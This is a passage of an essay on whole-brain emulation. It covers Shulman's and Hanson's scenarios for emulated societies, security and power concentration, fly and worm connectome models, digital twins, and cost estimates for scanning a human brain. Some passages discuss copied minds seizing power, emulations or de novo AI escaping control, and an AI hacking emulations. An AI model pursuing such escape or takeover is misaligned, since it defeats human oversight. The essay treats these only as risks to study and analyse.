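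The same loyalty could let one group seize power. A leader could staff an army, bureaucracy and police force with billions of copies of one trusted person, and assign a copy to watch each of the other residents. Dictators depend on officials who might disobey, but the copies would all share the motives of someone the leader had tested thoroughly. Shulman points out that such a force could protect either a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian state.

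Shulman concludes that superorganisms make it easier to form a singleton, a single authority able to control the whole world. A singleton could end the competitive pressure described above and hold back dangerous AI research, but if it had bad values, nobody would be left to replace it. Whether superorganisms reduce risk overall depends heavily on who the first emulations are, and Shulman recommends selecting, testing and cultivating them carefully before competition takes over.

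### What competition might remove from human life

Even an emulated society that never built a dangerous AI could lose most of what people care about. *Superintelligence 18*, another summary from the reading group on Bostrom's book, reports his worry that artificial minds might eventually have no consciousness or valuable experiences if these didn't help them earn wages. They might also hand over more and more of their thinking to outside services until little of the individual remained. If such minds replaced people, Earth could have an advanced civilisation with nobody to benefit from it. This would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition, so it belongs in e.

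Hanson's scenario is less bleak. He assumes that people understand brains too poorly to make more than a limited set of tweaks, so ems keep recognisably human minds. They work perhaps 12 hours per subjective day, but they needn't suffer hunger, pain or sickness, and they spend their free time in comfortable virtual worlds. In a passage quoted by the reading group, he compares people who reject this future to parents who disown their children, and asks them to study their descendants' lives carefully before rejecting it.

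A participant in the group's discussion objected that comfort would last only as long as it didn't distract ems from work, because ems who cared about their surroundings would lose their jobs to ems who didn't. Hanson replied that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. This seems more plausible for furniture than for friendship or raising children. Hanson himself wrote in a 1994 essay that children would usually be a poor investment.

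Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Bostrom is about timing. Hanson describes an economy of nearly unmodified emulated people, while Bostrom is also concerned with what happens after minds can be redesigned. If emulations ran 1,000 times faster than humans, these two periods might be only a few calendar months apart.

### Whether anyone could keep emulations secure

Both the wage model and the superorganism model usually assume that emulations, or the groups they belong to, control their own files. A thief who copies an emulated engineer gets a worker as well as the engineer's knowledge, whereas one who copies a company's designs still has to hire people to use them. Hanson warned that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might have millions of copies tortured into slavery, and suggested that cautious uploads might live in physical bodies whose skulls would self-destruct if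 anyone broke in.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the danger of emulation depends largely on security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over computing time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal.

Whether attackers or defenders usually win matters so much because a group of emulations that takes over some computers can run more copies of its best hackers on them, and those copies can take over more computers. This process stops early if defenders usually win, and emulations then have to buy or rent their hardware. But if attackers usually win, a small lead could grow into control of most of the world's computers. One of Eckersley and Sandberg's scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*,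 a thread on the forum of the science-fiction project Orion's Arm.

Defences that would stop almost any single attack can still fail against many attackers. Suppose an attack must get through three independent defences and has a 10% chance against each. A single attempt succeeds one time in a thousand, but a thousand separate attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. A fourth, equally strong defence reduces that to about 10%, but ten times as many attempts would raise it to 63% again. Emulated attackers could easily multiply their attempts by copying themselves. Defenders could also copy themselves to find and repair flaws, so copying doesn't automatically favour either side. As with backups, however, a flaw in shared software could let an attacker through every layer at once.

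Present-day experience with cybersecurity is not encouraging. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists an overall attacker advantage and inherent vulnerabilities among cyberspace's characteristics, along with the fact that people made cyberspace and can adapt it. An emulation project could use specialised hardware with far fewer functions than an ordinary computer, which would give attackers less to exploit. That might protect one small safety team, but it would be much harder to do for an economy with billions of emulations constantly moving between rented machines.

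Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour developing emulation in the open, with open scientific methods and free software, because they see some arguments that secure computers are possible. They think openness makes emulation safer if the computers running it can be secured, and possibly more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. Open development would make it harder for one group to monopolise emulated workers, but it would also give anyone who stole an emulated mind the software to run it.

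Spillover weakens their recommendation, because a project that published its neuron models and update rules would give AI developers the knowledge that Benson-Tilsen most wants to keep from them. Openness might therefore make a world with emulations safer while making it less likely that emulations come first. A possible compromise is to publish the security software and keep the neuroscience secret, although outsiders could not then check whether an emulation was faithful.

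They also think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. With less confidence, they suggest scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, so that more emulations exist at the start. A larger and more varied starting population would presumably make it harder for one clan to dominate. But computers have improved a great deal since 2014, so some of the benefit of starting early is already lost.

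### If de novo AI does the work instead

The largest problem for these models is that employers may never need emulated workers. *The Age of Em* assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrive. Hanson based this estimate on the rate of progress before large language models. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, reports that emulations, if anyone ever creates them, will probably come in the distant future or after AGI.

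If AGI comes first and costs less to run than an emulation, emulations could not earn enough to pay for their hardware. Emulated lawyers would not multiply rapidly, and their clans would not compete with one another. Emulations might still exist as a way for people to live longer, or as trusted overseers, but savings or taxes would have to fund them. Competition would shape AI systems far more than emulations.

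Security would matter even more. A participant in the Orion's Arm thread suggested that a capable non-human AI would find it fairly easy to hack or enslave an emulation. Shulman's reasoning about copies also applies to any software whose copies share stable goals and don't resist deletion, so AI systems that never had human values might also form superorganisms.

Emulations could still come first if governments halted AGI development for a long time. But a world able to enforce that halt wouldn't much resemble the lightly regulated one in Hanson's model. Its governments would presumably already be monitoring large computers, which emulations would also need, so they could extend the monitoring to how emulations are copied and how fast they run before the first one ran. If the monitoring broke down, emulations and de novo AI might escape control at about the same time.

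### The institutions an emulated society would need

Secure hardware would have to protect emulations from the hardware's owners as well as from thieves. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) counts one person as extremely vulnerable to another if the first needs something to flourish that only the second can provide and is free to refuse. An emulation fits this definition closely, because whoever controls its computer can erase it or alter its mind. Choosing a researcher with excellent motives therefore isn't enough for proposal (b), since the safety team would be only as trustworthy as the people able to edit it.

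Owners might have good commercial reasons to abuse that power. A 2016 Econlib post about Hanson's book argues that, without legal or moral barriers, self-interest would lead owners to choose docile people and enslave their copies. Hanson thinks that slavery would be possible but that low wages would remove most of the profit. He may be right about the profit, but owners could also want obedience. Biological engineers who think a project is dangerous can resign or warn the public. A company staffed by docile copies would lack that protection when deciding whether to release a risky AI.

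Chomanski concludes that competing institutions with many centres of power would probably protect emulations better than a central monopoly. An emulation that could move to another host would depend less on its current one. Limits on copying, however, would probably have to be global, because a country that allowed unlimited copying could outgrow its neighbours within months. Hanson says that strong global coordination could stop copies from driving down wages, but would require strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. A ban on dangerous AI would probably have to be global too.

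These needs might be compatible if one authority enforced a few rules worldwide and many independent hosts ran the emulations. The authority would need to know how many copies were running and whether anyone was building forbidden AI, but it wouldn't need the power to edit or delete citizens. Hanson suggests that police could send in a copy to study private information and report only legal violations, which would make inspections less intrusive. The authority's own staff would be the greatest danger. Mixed teams from rival lineages, as in Shulman's treaty inspections, would at least prevent one lineage from supplying the entire police force.

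Voting would also have to change, since under one vote per emulation a candidate could win by making copies. Participants in the reading group proposed giving each family of copies one vote and making the family responsible for supporting its members. Others asked when a copy had changed enough to leave the family, and who would protect it from abuse before then. One suggested a yearly quota of new independent families, tied to economic growth. Another observed that the arrangement assumed a power strong enough to enforce it, which again implies a singleton.

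Hanson thinks votes weighted by speed might work, with intrusive monitoring. Eight million emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would then have as many votes as eight billion biological people. If each clan of emulations had only one vote, biological people would outvote the emulations even though the emulations did nearly all the work. Neither arrangement looks stable without some rights that a majority couldn't remove.

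Property would be the most important of these for people who stayed biological, since they could no longer earn much. Hanson expects them to live comfortably if they own shares in the growing economy, and the reading group's organiser agrees that modest investments would probably be enough. To help people with nothing to invest, Hanson would rather tax uploads and copying than ban them. He acknowledges that, counted per copy, the tax would move money from the poor to the relatively rich. He also warns against making it especially heavy, because he thinks the best way to keep the peace is to let uploads live, work and trade with everyone else.

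## What experiments on animal brains have shown so far

Nobody has yet emulated any animal, even a worm. Researchers have mapped the whole nervous system of a fly, built models of small brains that reproduce a few behaviours, and run a very simplified model with as many neurons as a human brain, but no project has combined all the steps of emulation.

Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed five animals, and their figures show how quickly the data thin out as brains get bigger:

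| Animal | Neurons | Share mapped down to synapses | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All, in several individuals | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | All imaged, corrections under way | About 80% |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | All | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% | About 1% |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% | A tiny local sample |

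Under one definition, a model is "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons. No method can yet record that share of any animal's neurons at once.

### The worm

Biologists published the connectome of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long, in 1986, after 15 years of work that included tracing neurons by hand through printed electron microscope images. An ordinary home computer can run a model of a nervous system that size. Wiring data and computing power are probably not enough for emulation, since nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation of the worm.

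One of the most advanced attempts is BAAIWorm, from 2024. Its developers modelled 136 of the worm's neurons, dividing each into compartments less than two micrometres long and including 14 types of ion channel, the pores that let electric current through a cell's membrane. They checked five model neurons against electrical recordings from real ones and estimated the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. Then they adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms, and attached the network to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm crawls towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. Removing the model's synapses impairs its crawling, so the network helps to produce the movement.

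However, this is one behaviour, produced by fewer than half the neurons. A real worm also sleeps, searches systematically when its food disappears, and learns which smells go with food.

Zanichelli and colleagues give several reasons why progress has been slow. One is that researchers have directly measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, had to fill in the rest from similar channels in other animals.

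The worm's neurons also send many signals outside their synapses. They release neuropeptides, short protein-like molecules that can act on cells the releasing neuron isn't wired to. Researchers have identified 461 neuropeptide-receptor pairings. In one experiment, researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't travel as researchers would predict from the connectome. No simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides yet.

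Activity is hard to record because the worm's whole body bends as it crawls, which makes each neuron difficult to track. One of the larger datasets has 16 minutes of recording from each of about 60 freely moving worms, covering around 150 neurons at fewer than two images a second. That isn't much data for fitting a model with thousands of synapses.

Worms also differ from one another more than people once assumed. As many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. The 1986 connectome combined tissue from five animals. A model that combines wiring from some worms with neural activity from others can at best represent an average worm.

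The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposes to make up for the shortage of electrical measurements by mapping the molecules in each neuron as well as the wiring, then inferring the neuron's behavior from its molecules. The first test case is the worm. If the method failed in an animal with only 302 neurons, there would be little reason to expect it to work in a human.

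### The fruit fly

The fly's wiring has been more informative than the worm's. According to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the FlyWire project used software to trace the neurons of an adult fly's brain, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting the errors. The resulting map includes about 50 million synapses.

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a working model built from this map with few assumptions. Each of the model's 127,400 neurons adds up its inputs, which leak away over time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. All the neurons have the same electrical properties. The strength of a connection depends on how many synapses it contains, and whether it excites or inhibits depends on which chemical the neuron probably releases. The team adjusted only one number, the strength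 of a single synapse's effect.

They then activated the neurons that detect sugar and watched a motor neuron called MN9, which lifts the largest segment of the fly's proboscis when it feeds. MN9 fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 simulation out of 100, so the response depends on the fly's wiring. The model also identified the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae when something touches them.

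For a harder test, the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and compared the results with the model's predictions. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and ten of them did. Of the 95 types it predicted would not, four did. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but a model that always predicted "nothing" would have scored 87%, because only 14 types caused extension. Finding ten of those 14 with only one false alarm is more impressive.

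The model missed a type of neuron that seems to trigger feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. This is probably because every neuron in the model is silent until something activates it, and inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. The model also missed a type that appears to rely on neuropeptides, which the connectome doesn't show. The same gap has held back models of the worm.

### The "uploaded" fly

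In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of this brain model controlling a simulated body. The fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats. According to Carboncopies, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and the claim drew millions of views. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, who said he had urged the company not to make that claim without very good evidence.

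Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the system works. It repeats four steps:

1. Events in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons. For example, virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads over the next 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads a few of the fly's descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these. In the model, two of them control steering and another controls walking speed.
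4. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate the way real flies walk, turn these commands into leg movements. The movements change what the fly senses next.

The connectome therefore influences when the fly turns, grooms and eats, but the walking comes from the trained controllers. The team chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron affects the body. They also connected a model of the fly's visual system, but they call its activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing from the simulation.

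The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* raised the question of how the simulated brain could control a body without a modelled spinal cord. In a real fly, the ventral nerve cord serves as the spinal cord, and Eon replaced it with trained controllers.

A team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington replied with a deliberately absurd experiment. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to link the two, rewarding it when the legs moved like a real fly's. The fly walked, so a lifelike walk is not evidence that a fly's brain is controlling the body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes another neuroscientist, Srinivas Turaga, who thinks any random network might have produced Eon's walking fly. Shiu partly agreed and told the magazine, "this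 is not a full blown copy of a fly."

The sphinx isn't an exact copy of Eon's method. The Transmitter reports that Eon also joined its parts by training with rewards, whereas Eon Systems describes links chosen by hand and controllers trained by imitation. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had not released the part that connects the brain to the body, so outsiders couldn't tell which account was right. The scientists who reviewed the sphinx paper supported its criticism but pointed out that it lacked controls, such as a random network in place of the worm's. One added that a worm's neurons also produce rhythms, which might have helped with walking.

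Eon could answer much of the criticism by shuffling the connectome and rerunning the simulated fly. If the fly still found its food and groomed itself at the right moments, the wiring would be irrelevant to those behaviors. Shiu's original model passed a similar test for feeding, so the embodied fly might pass part of this one.

Newer maps fill one of the gaps. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* reports a map, published in June 2026, of the fly's nervous system, which has around 160,000 neurons. Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026) describes another map, MaleCNS, which covers the brain and nerve cord of an adult male and has about 166,700 neurons. Programmers soon used MaleCNS to play the video games *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most don't show a real path from sensation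 to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly had trained heavily on a single track and barely used what it saw. Other demonstrations added a trained network on top of the connectome that was flexible enough to have learned the game with almost anything underneath.

### The zebrafish larva

A zebrafish larva has fewer neurons than a fly, but it is a vertebrate, so its brain has more in common with a human's than a fly's does. It is also transparent, so researchers can observe most of its brain through a microscope while it is alive. They usually track calcium, which rises inside a neuron when it fires, and take between one and 30 images a second. Some of the fish's motor neurons fire in bursts of 40 to 50 spikes a second, which is too fast for the images to show each spike separately.

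Researchers have imaged the fish's whole brain in enough detail to see synapses, and are now correcting errors in the automatic tracing of its neurons. So far, they have mostly modelled particular circuits. One model uses part of the wiring to predict the activity that keeps the fish's eyes in position. Others include simulated bodies and reproduce the fish's tendency to swim along with a moving scene.

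The larva may be most valuable because researchers can record the activity of most of its brain and then map the same brain. They could then build a model from the map alone and check it against the recordings from that fish. Zanichelli and colleagues say such paired data are exceptionally rare, although their proposal for inferring function from structure in larger brains depends on such data.

### Pieces of mouse and human cortex

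In mammals, researchers have mapped only small blocks of brain tissue. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Researchers now aim to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the mouse brain.

The comparable human map covers about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex. Researchers identified roughly 16,000 cells in it but have fully corrected the reconstructions of only 104 neurons. So far, the map is much more useful for studying the shapes of human neurons than for simulating them.

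A model of a block of cortex can't reproduce an animal's behaviour, because it leaves out the rest of the brain and the body. Many of the inputs to the block's neurons come from outside it, so a modeller has to invent them. The maps show that methods developed for flies also work on mammalian tissue, although extending them to a whole human brain would cost vastly more.

### A model with 86 billion neurons

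Other researchers have instead simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, but with very little biological detail. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Max Schons published by Asimov Press, describes a 2024 run at Fudan University in China that simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. The run covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of normal speed, which would have taken around ten hours.

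The team based the wiring on an MRI scan of one author's brain. MRI is too coarse to show individual neurons, so they had to guess which neuron connects to which. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth as many as a real neuron has. The model contains almost nothing about that author's memories or character.

It does show that existing computers can handle that many simple neurons, though slowly. At 1/120 speed, an emulation would need four months to live through a day. In Salamon's example of a four-year lead, a safety team running at that speed would get about 12 subjective days of work. Real neurons and synapses would need more computing power than these simple ones, so the first human emulations on the same machine would be even slower.

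### Why matching a behaviour is not enough

Work on animal models has hardly begun to test whether an emulation would keep the memories and skills of the particular brain scanned. The FlyWire map came from one fly, but Shiu and colleagues tested their predictions on other flies. The tests worked because nearly all flies extend the proboscis when they taste sugar. They provide good evidence about what flies have in common, but none about whether the model kept anything unique to the scanned fly.

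Individual flies behave differently, and they learn from experience. A better test would be to train one fly to avoid one smell and another to avoid a different smell, then map both brains and see whether the model built from each map avoids the smell that fly was trained to avoid. None of the models described above has passed a test like this. Shiu's model would probably do poorly, because it gives every synapse an effect of the same size and so would miss any memory stored as a change in a synapse's strength.

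Most of the models also keep their synapses fixed, which is a sensible shortcut for studying a reflex that is over in a second. But it leaves them unable to learn, a defect Dalrymple expected human uploads to share while the update rules remain unknown. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models for plasticity on a scale that runs from static synapses to connections that grow and disappear as in a living brain. No existing model has all the parts that Asimov Press says a real emulation must have, which include wiring, plasticity, realistic neural activity, and the hormones and other cells that influence that activity.

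*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) compares 12 landmark simulations on ten biological measures. It finds that the simulations are strong on connectivity, but that developers have done little to validate how the simulations behave. It attributes this more to a shortage of good experimental data than to hardware or algorithms.

Results from flies may also make emulation look easier than it will be for people. Mineault points out that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that much of their behavior comes directly from their wiring, while learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. A model that ignores learning can therefore get a lot right about a fly, but such a model of a human would leave out most of what made that person worth choosing for a safety team.

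### Models trained on brain recordings

Some researchers train an artificial network to predict brain activity without mapping the brain's wiring. They record the activity of an animal's neurons, give the network the earlier part of the recording, and adjust the network until it accurately predicts what comes next. The network's parts need not correspond to real neurons or synapses.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe networks built from pooled recordings of 284 worms. The networks predicted neural activity fairly well for up to about 20 seconds, and accuracy improved steadily with more data. On that trend, predicting about two minutes of activity would take roughly 30 times as much data, or recordings from about 8,400 worms. The networks received no data on what the worms were sensing and did not predict their behaviour.

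In 2025, a team led by Andreas Tolias at Stanford published a more ambitious version for the mouse. They showed film clips to mice and recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex. They used more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice to train a foundation model, a large network that developers can adapt to new cases with little extra data. The network uses the video and information such as how the mouse is moving and where it is looking to predict how each neuron will respond. Most of the network is shared between mice, so the team needs only a short recording from a new mouse to fit the remaining parts and make a "digital twin" of that animal.

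The twin's predictions were also accurate for kinds of image that weren't in its training, such as moving dots and patterns of noise. This is better evidence than a match on more film clips, because a network that had only memorised typical responses to films should have failed. But the twin covers only one part of the brain, and it predicts how neurons react to images, not what the mouse wants or will do next.

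*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 research roadmap, proposes going further and building "embodied digital twins". Developers would train a network on both brain activity and behaviour, then run it by feeding each prediction back in as the starting point for the next. They would connect it to a simulated body in a virtual world, so that its actions changed what it sensed. Eon's fly has a similar setup, but its brain model comes from a connectome instead of recordings.

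Such twins could arrive well before emulations. Building them doesn't require slicing up a brain, tracing every neuron or working out the update rules, and AI developers already know how to improve a network by giving it more data. The advantage is smaller for humans. Researchers can record about a million neurons at once in a mouse, but detailed recordings from people come only from hospital patients and cover tiny areas.

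For AI safety, it matters whether a twin of a trustworthy person would also be trustworthy. Participants in the dialogue about Dalrymple's plan worried that a twin might behave differently from the person in new situations, and recordings alone are unlikely to rule this out. Zanichelli and colleagues say that passively recording neurons often doesn't determine a model's parameters, so many different networks could fit the same data.

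If a person's digital twin came mostly from a network trained on many people, with an hour of recording supplying the rest, it might talk and react very much like that person but have roughly average values. The mouse recordings may also miss the parts of the brain that matter most, since they come from the cortex and not from the deeper regions where Byrnes locates the social instincts.

The digital sphinx shows how easily training can hide such gaps, because its trained network produced a good walk from the wrong animal's brain. In animals, developers could look for these gaps by switching chosen neurons on or off with light and checking whether the twin changes in the same way. This would rule out many networks that fit the recordings for the wrong reasons. Doing this in people would require genetically altering their neurons, so tests of a human twin would probably be much weaker.

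## Estimates of what it would take to scan and run a human brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as a fly's, and roughly 170 trillion synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues give the most thorough estimates of what it would take to scan and run a human brain. The 2026 memo builds on their work and adds costs, speeds and numbers of machines. Its author wrote it with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, and says the ideas are the author's own but the model wrote most of the appendices. Most of the memo's arithmetic is in those appendices, and much of it agrees with Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, but some of it is wrong.

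### Scanning the tissue

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, so a scan needs a resolution of roughly 10 to 20 nanometres to follow them and identify synapses. At 10 nanometres, a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 × 10^21 voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. At two bytes per voxel, the scan would take up 2.4 zettabytes, or about 15% of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. Researchers have compressed such images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace. The same compression would reduce a whole-brain scan to about 19 exabytes. The largest data centres hold several exabytes, so storage would be expensive but probably not the main obstacle.

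Electron microscopy is the proven method. The fastest microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones and, allowing for downtime, record 100 to 200 million voxels per second. At the higher rate, 20 of them would need about four years to scan a mouse brain. The memo wrongly describes this scan as already done. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so scanning one would take 190,000 microscope-years, or twice that at the lower rate. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a separate estimate of 30,000 microscopes running for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years, which falls between those two figures.

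Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can see the synapses. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel that swells, making it 16 to 24 times wider. A recent version, LICONN, showed mouse tissue in enough detail to trace its neurons, but took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Other light microscopes record voxels 56 times faster, though not yet sharply enough.

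| Method | Microscope-years for a human brain | Purchase cost if each microscope lasts four years |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | $24–475 billion |
| Expansion microscopy, as demonstrated | 900,000 | $45–110 billion |
| Expansion microscopy with faster microscopes | 16,000 | $0.7–1 billion |

The last row is by far the cheapest, but it relies on a microscope that nobody has built. Finishing in one year would also require all 16,000 microscopes at once, which would cost about $3–4 billion.

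The memo estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 people would need a year to prepare the tissue, in 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre each. The appendix contains two mistakes. It gives the width of a block expanded 16-fold as 16 centimetres instead of 1.6, and so overstates the volume of gel a thousandfold. It also allows 6.5 hours to image each block, which is how long LICONN took to image a thousandth of a block. Even the faster microscopes would need almost five days per block. Neither mistake affects the number of microscopes, which the memo calculates separately, but they are a good reason to check the appendix's other figures.

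X-rays can pass through tissue several millimetres thick, which makes them attractive for large brains. An international collaboration called SYNAPSE can image a cubic millimetre per minute, fast enough to cover a human brain in 2.3 years. But its resolution is 300 nanometres, about 20 times too coarse. Expanding the tissue 20-fold in each direction would solve that, but it would also increase the volume to be imaged 8,000-fold.

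Electron microscopy records little of the brain's chemistry, whereas expansion microscopy can label four to six proteins in each round of imaging and up to 20 over several rounds. Labelling 20 proteins would take about four rounds, or 64,000 microscope-years with the faster microscopes, because each round repeats the imaging. Software can be trained to predict some proteins from the shape of a synapse, which would save some of these rounds. But the Asimov Press essay warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels. A team that discovered this only after the scan couldn't collect the missing data.

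### Tracing the neurons

Researchers have mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, where experts needed more than 3.5 hours per neuron to proofread, or correct, the software's tracing. At that rate, proofreading a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working for a year.

Until recently, proofreading was expected to make up most of the cost even for a mouse. According to Asimov Press, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it another $7–21 billion, and that the project could take 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same Wellcome report for a proofreading cost of "upwards of $1 billion", but their own figures support the higher estimate. They estimate that a difficult mouse neuron takes about 40 hours to proofread, or $400 at $10 an hour. At that rate, 70 million neurons would cost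 $28 billion.

The essay now claims that a mouse connectome is possible in about five years for $100 million. This estimate relies partly on PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google that checks whether a reconstructed neuron has a plausible shape. Its developers report in a preprint that it lets people proofread 84 times as much tissue in the same time. If that holds for a whole brain, Wellcome's estimate of the proofreading cost falls to between $83 million and $250 million, so proofreading alone could use up the $100 million. The same essay later puts the cost of a first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions", which is easier to believe.

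Even an 84-fold improvement would leave 3.6 billion hours of proofreading for a human brain, enough to occupy 1.8 million people for a year. The total cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to around $100 in recent work on small animals. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) projects that it will fall to about $1 by 2030, which would bring the cost of a human connectome to $86 billion. That is close to the essay's estimate of about $100 billion for the first one and tens of billions for each later one. The memo estimates a few billion dollars because it assumes that advanced AI will do nearly all the proofreading.

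Another approach is to give each neuron a "barcode", a distinctive combination of proteins that identifies its fragments. The nonprofit E11 Bio is developing this for whole mouse brains. Viruses usually carry the genes for these proteins into the neurons, which must be alive to make the proteins. A person would therefore need gene therapy throughout the brain before being scanned, but one of the better viruses for injection into the blood reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells.

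### Fast signalling and slow learning

A wiring diagram doesn't specify how neurons respond to their inputs or how those responses change. The memo divides this problem by timescale. Over milliseconds, a neuron combines its inputs and either fires or doesn't. Neuroscientists have had good equations for this since 1952, when Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published their model of a nerve impulse. Over the next few seconds, a busy synapse may temporarily weaken or strengthen, and fairly simple formulas fit this too. Researchers don't know how much detail an emulation needs at these timescales, but they can find out by testing models of small animals.

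The update rules cover slower changes, in which synapses change strength for hours or days and connections grow and disappear over days to weeks. One common rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens it if the sending neuron fires shortly after. The basic version fails when neurons fire in rapid bursts. More complicated versions can handle bursts, but researchers developed them from neurons under artificial stimulation, and nobody knows how well they describe ordinary activity in a living brain.

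Better rules are hard to find because the methods that show a synapse in full detail also destroy it, so researchers cannot look again a day later to see what changed.

Mistakes in the update rules would probably alter a person more than small mistakes in fast signalling. Some people can still think and speak after losing a large amount of brain tissue to injury or surgery, while fairly small chemical changes can have wide effects. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation. Common antidepressants change how people process emotions, and losing sleep interferes with storing new memories. Changing one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects thinking. Simple update rules leave out the chemistry behind these effects, which is why the memo compares errors in them to long-term drug use.

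This comparison suggests some room for error, since people's brains differ chemically and most people are sane. But a person taking a drug still has a brain that regulates itself, while an emulation's self-regulation would depend on the same imperfect rules. If an error made synapses 1% stronger every subjective day and nothing corrected it, they would be 38 times too strong after a year. Real brains have mechanisms that return synapses to a normal range, but the modellers would have to reproduce those accurately as well.

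### Measuring the update rules

The most direct method in the memo is to grow human neurons in a dish. Technicians would let a known type of neuron mature for one to three months, stimulate it in a chosen way, preserve it at a chosen moment, and measure which molecules had changed. Each measurement would cost $30–100 by the memo's estimate.

The total cost depends on how many conditions affect learning. For example, testing 1,000 types of neuron with ten patterns of input, in ten chemical environments and at ten moments, would take a million measurements and cost about $100 million. If two more factors mattered, each with ten possible values, it would take 100 million measurements and cost $5–10 billion. The results might still be misleading, because neurons in a dish may not learn as they would in a brain.

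Researchers could instead simulate the molecules inside a synapse. The memo describes a recent simulation of a single dendritic spine, a tiny bump on a neuron where a synapse often forms. It covered one chemical pathway for ten seconds and took about 2,400 processor-hours. Learning involves many pathways over minutes or hours, so the memo estimates that a useful simulation would cost $20,000 to $2 million. Each simulation would record every molecule throughout and might replace 10 to 100 laboratory measurements, but it still wouldn't be cheaper than making those measurements. However, an advanced AI might find much more efficient simulation algorithms, whereas it couldn't do much to make neurons mature faster.

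Most of this cost would probably arise only once. According to the memo, people are likely to differ more in their wiring than in their update rules, so modellers could reuse the rules and adjust them for each person's genes. Developers of neuromorphic AI could also reuse the rules.

### The computer

How much computing an emulation needs depends on how much detail it must include. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues work through two cases near the lower end. The more detailed case divides each neuron into five compartments and includes synaptic changes that last a few seconds. Neither case includes long-term learning.

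The memo's estimate for the more detailed case is 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second, which would take about 200,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. About 98% of these operations simulate synapses, because the program performs eight operations on each of 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second. Zanichelli and colleagues thought a cluster like xAI's Colossus, which then had 100,000 H100s, might be enough. The memo's estimate is more realistic because their comparison uses the chips' top speed for multiplying large matrices, which is the main work in training AI models but only a small part of simulating neurons.

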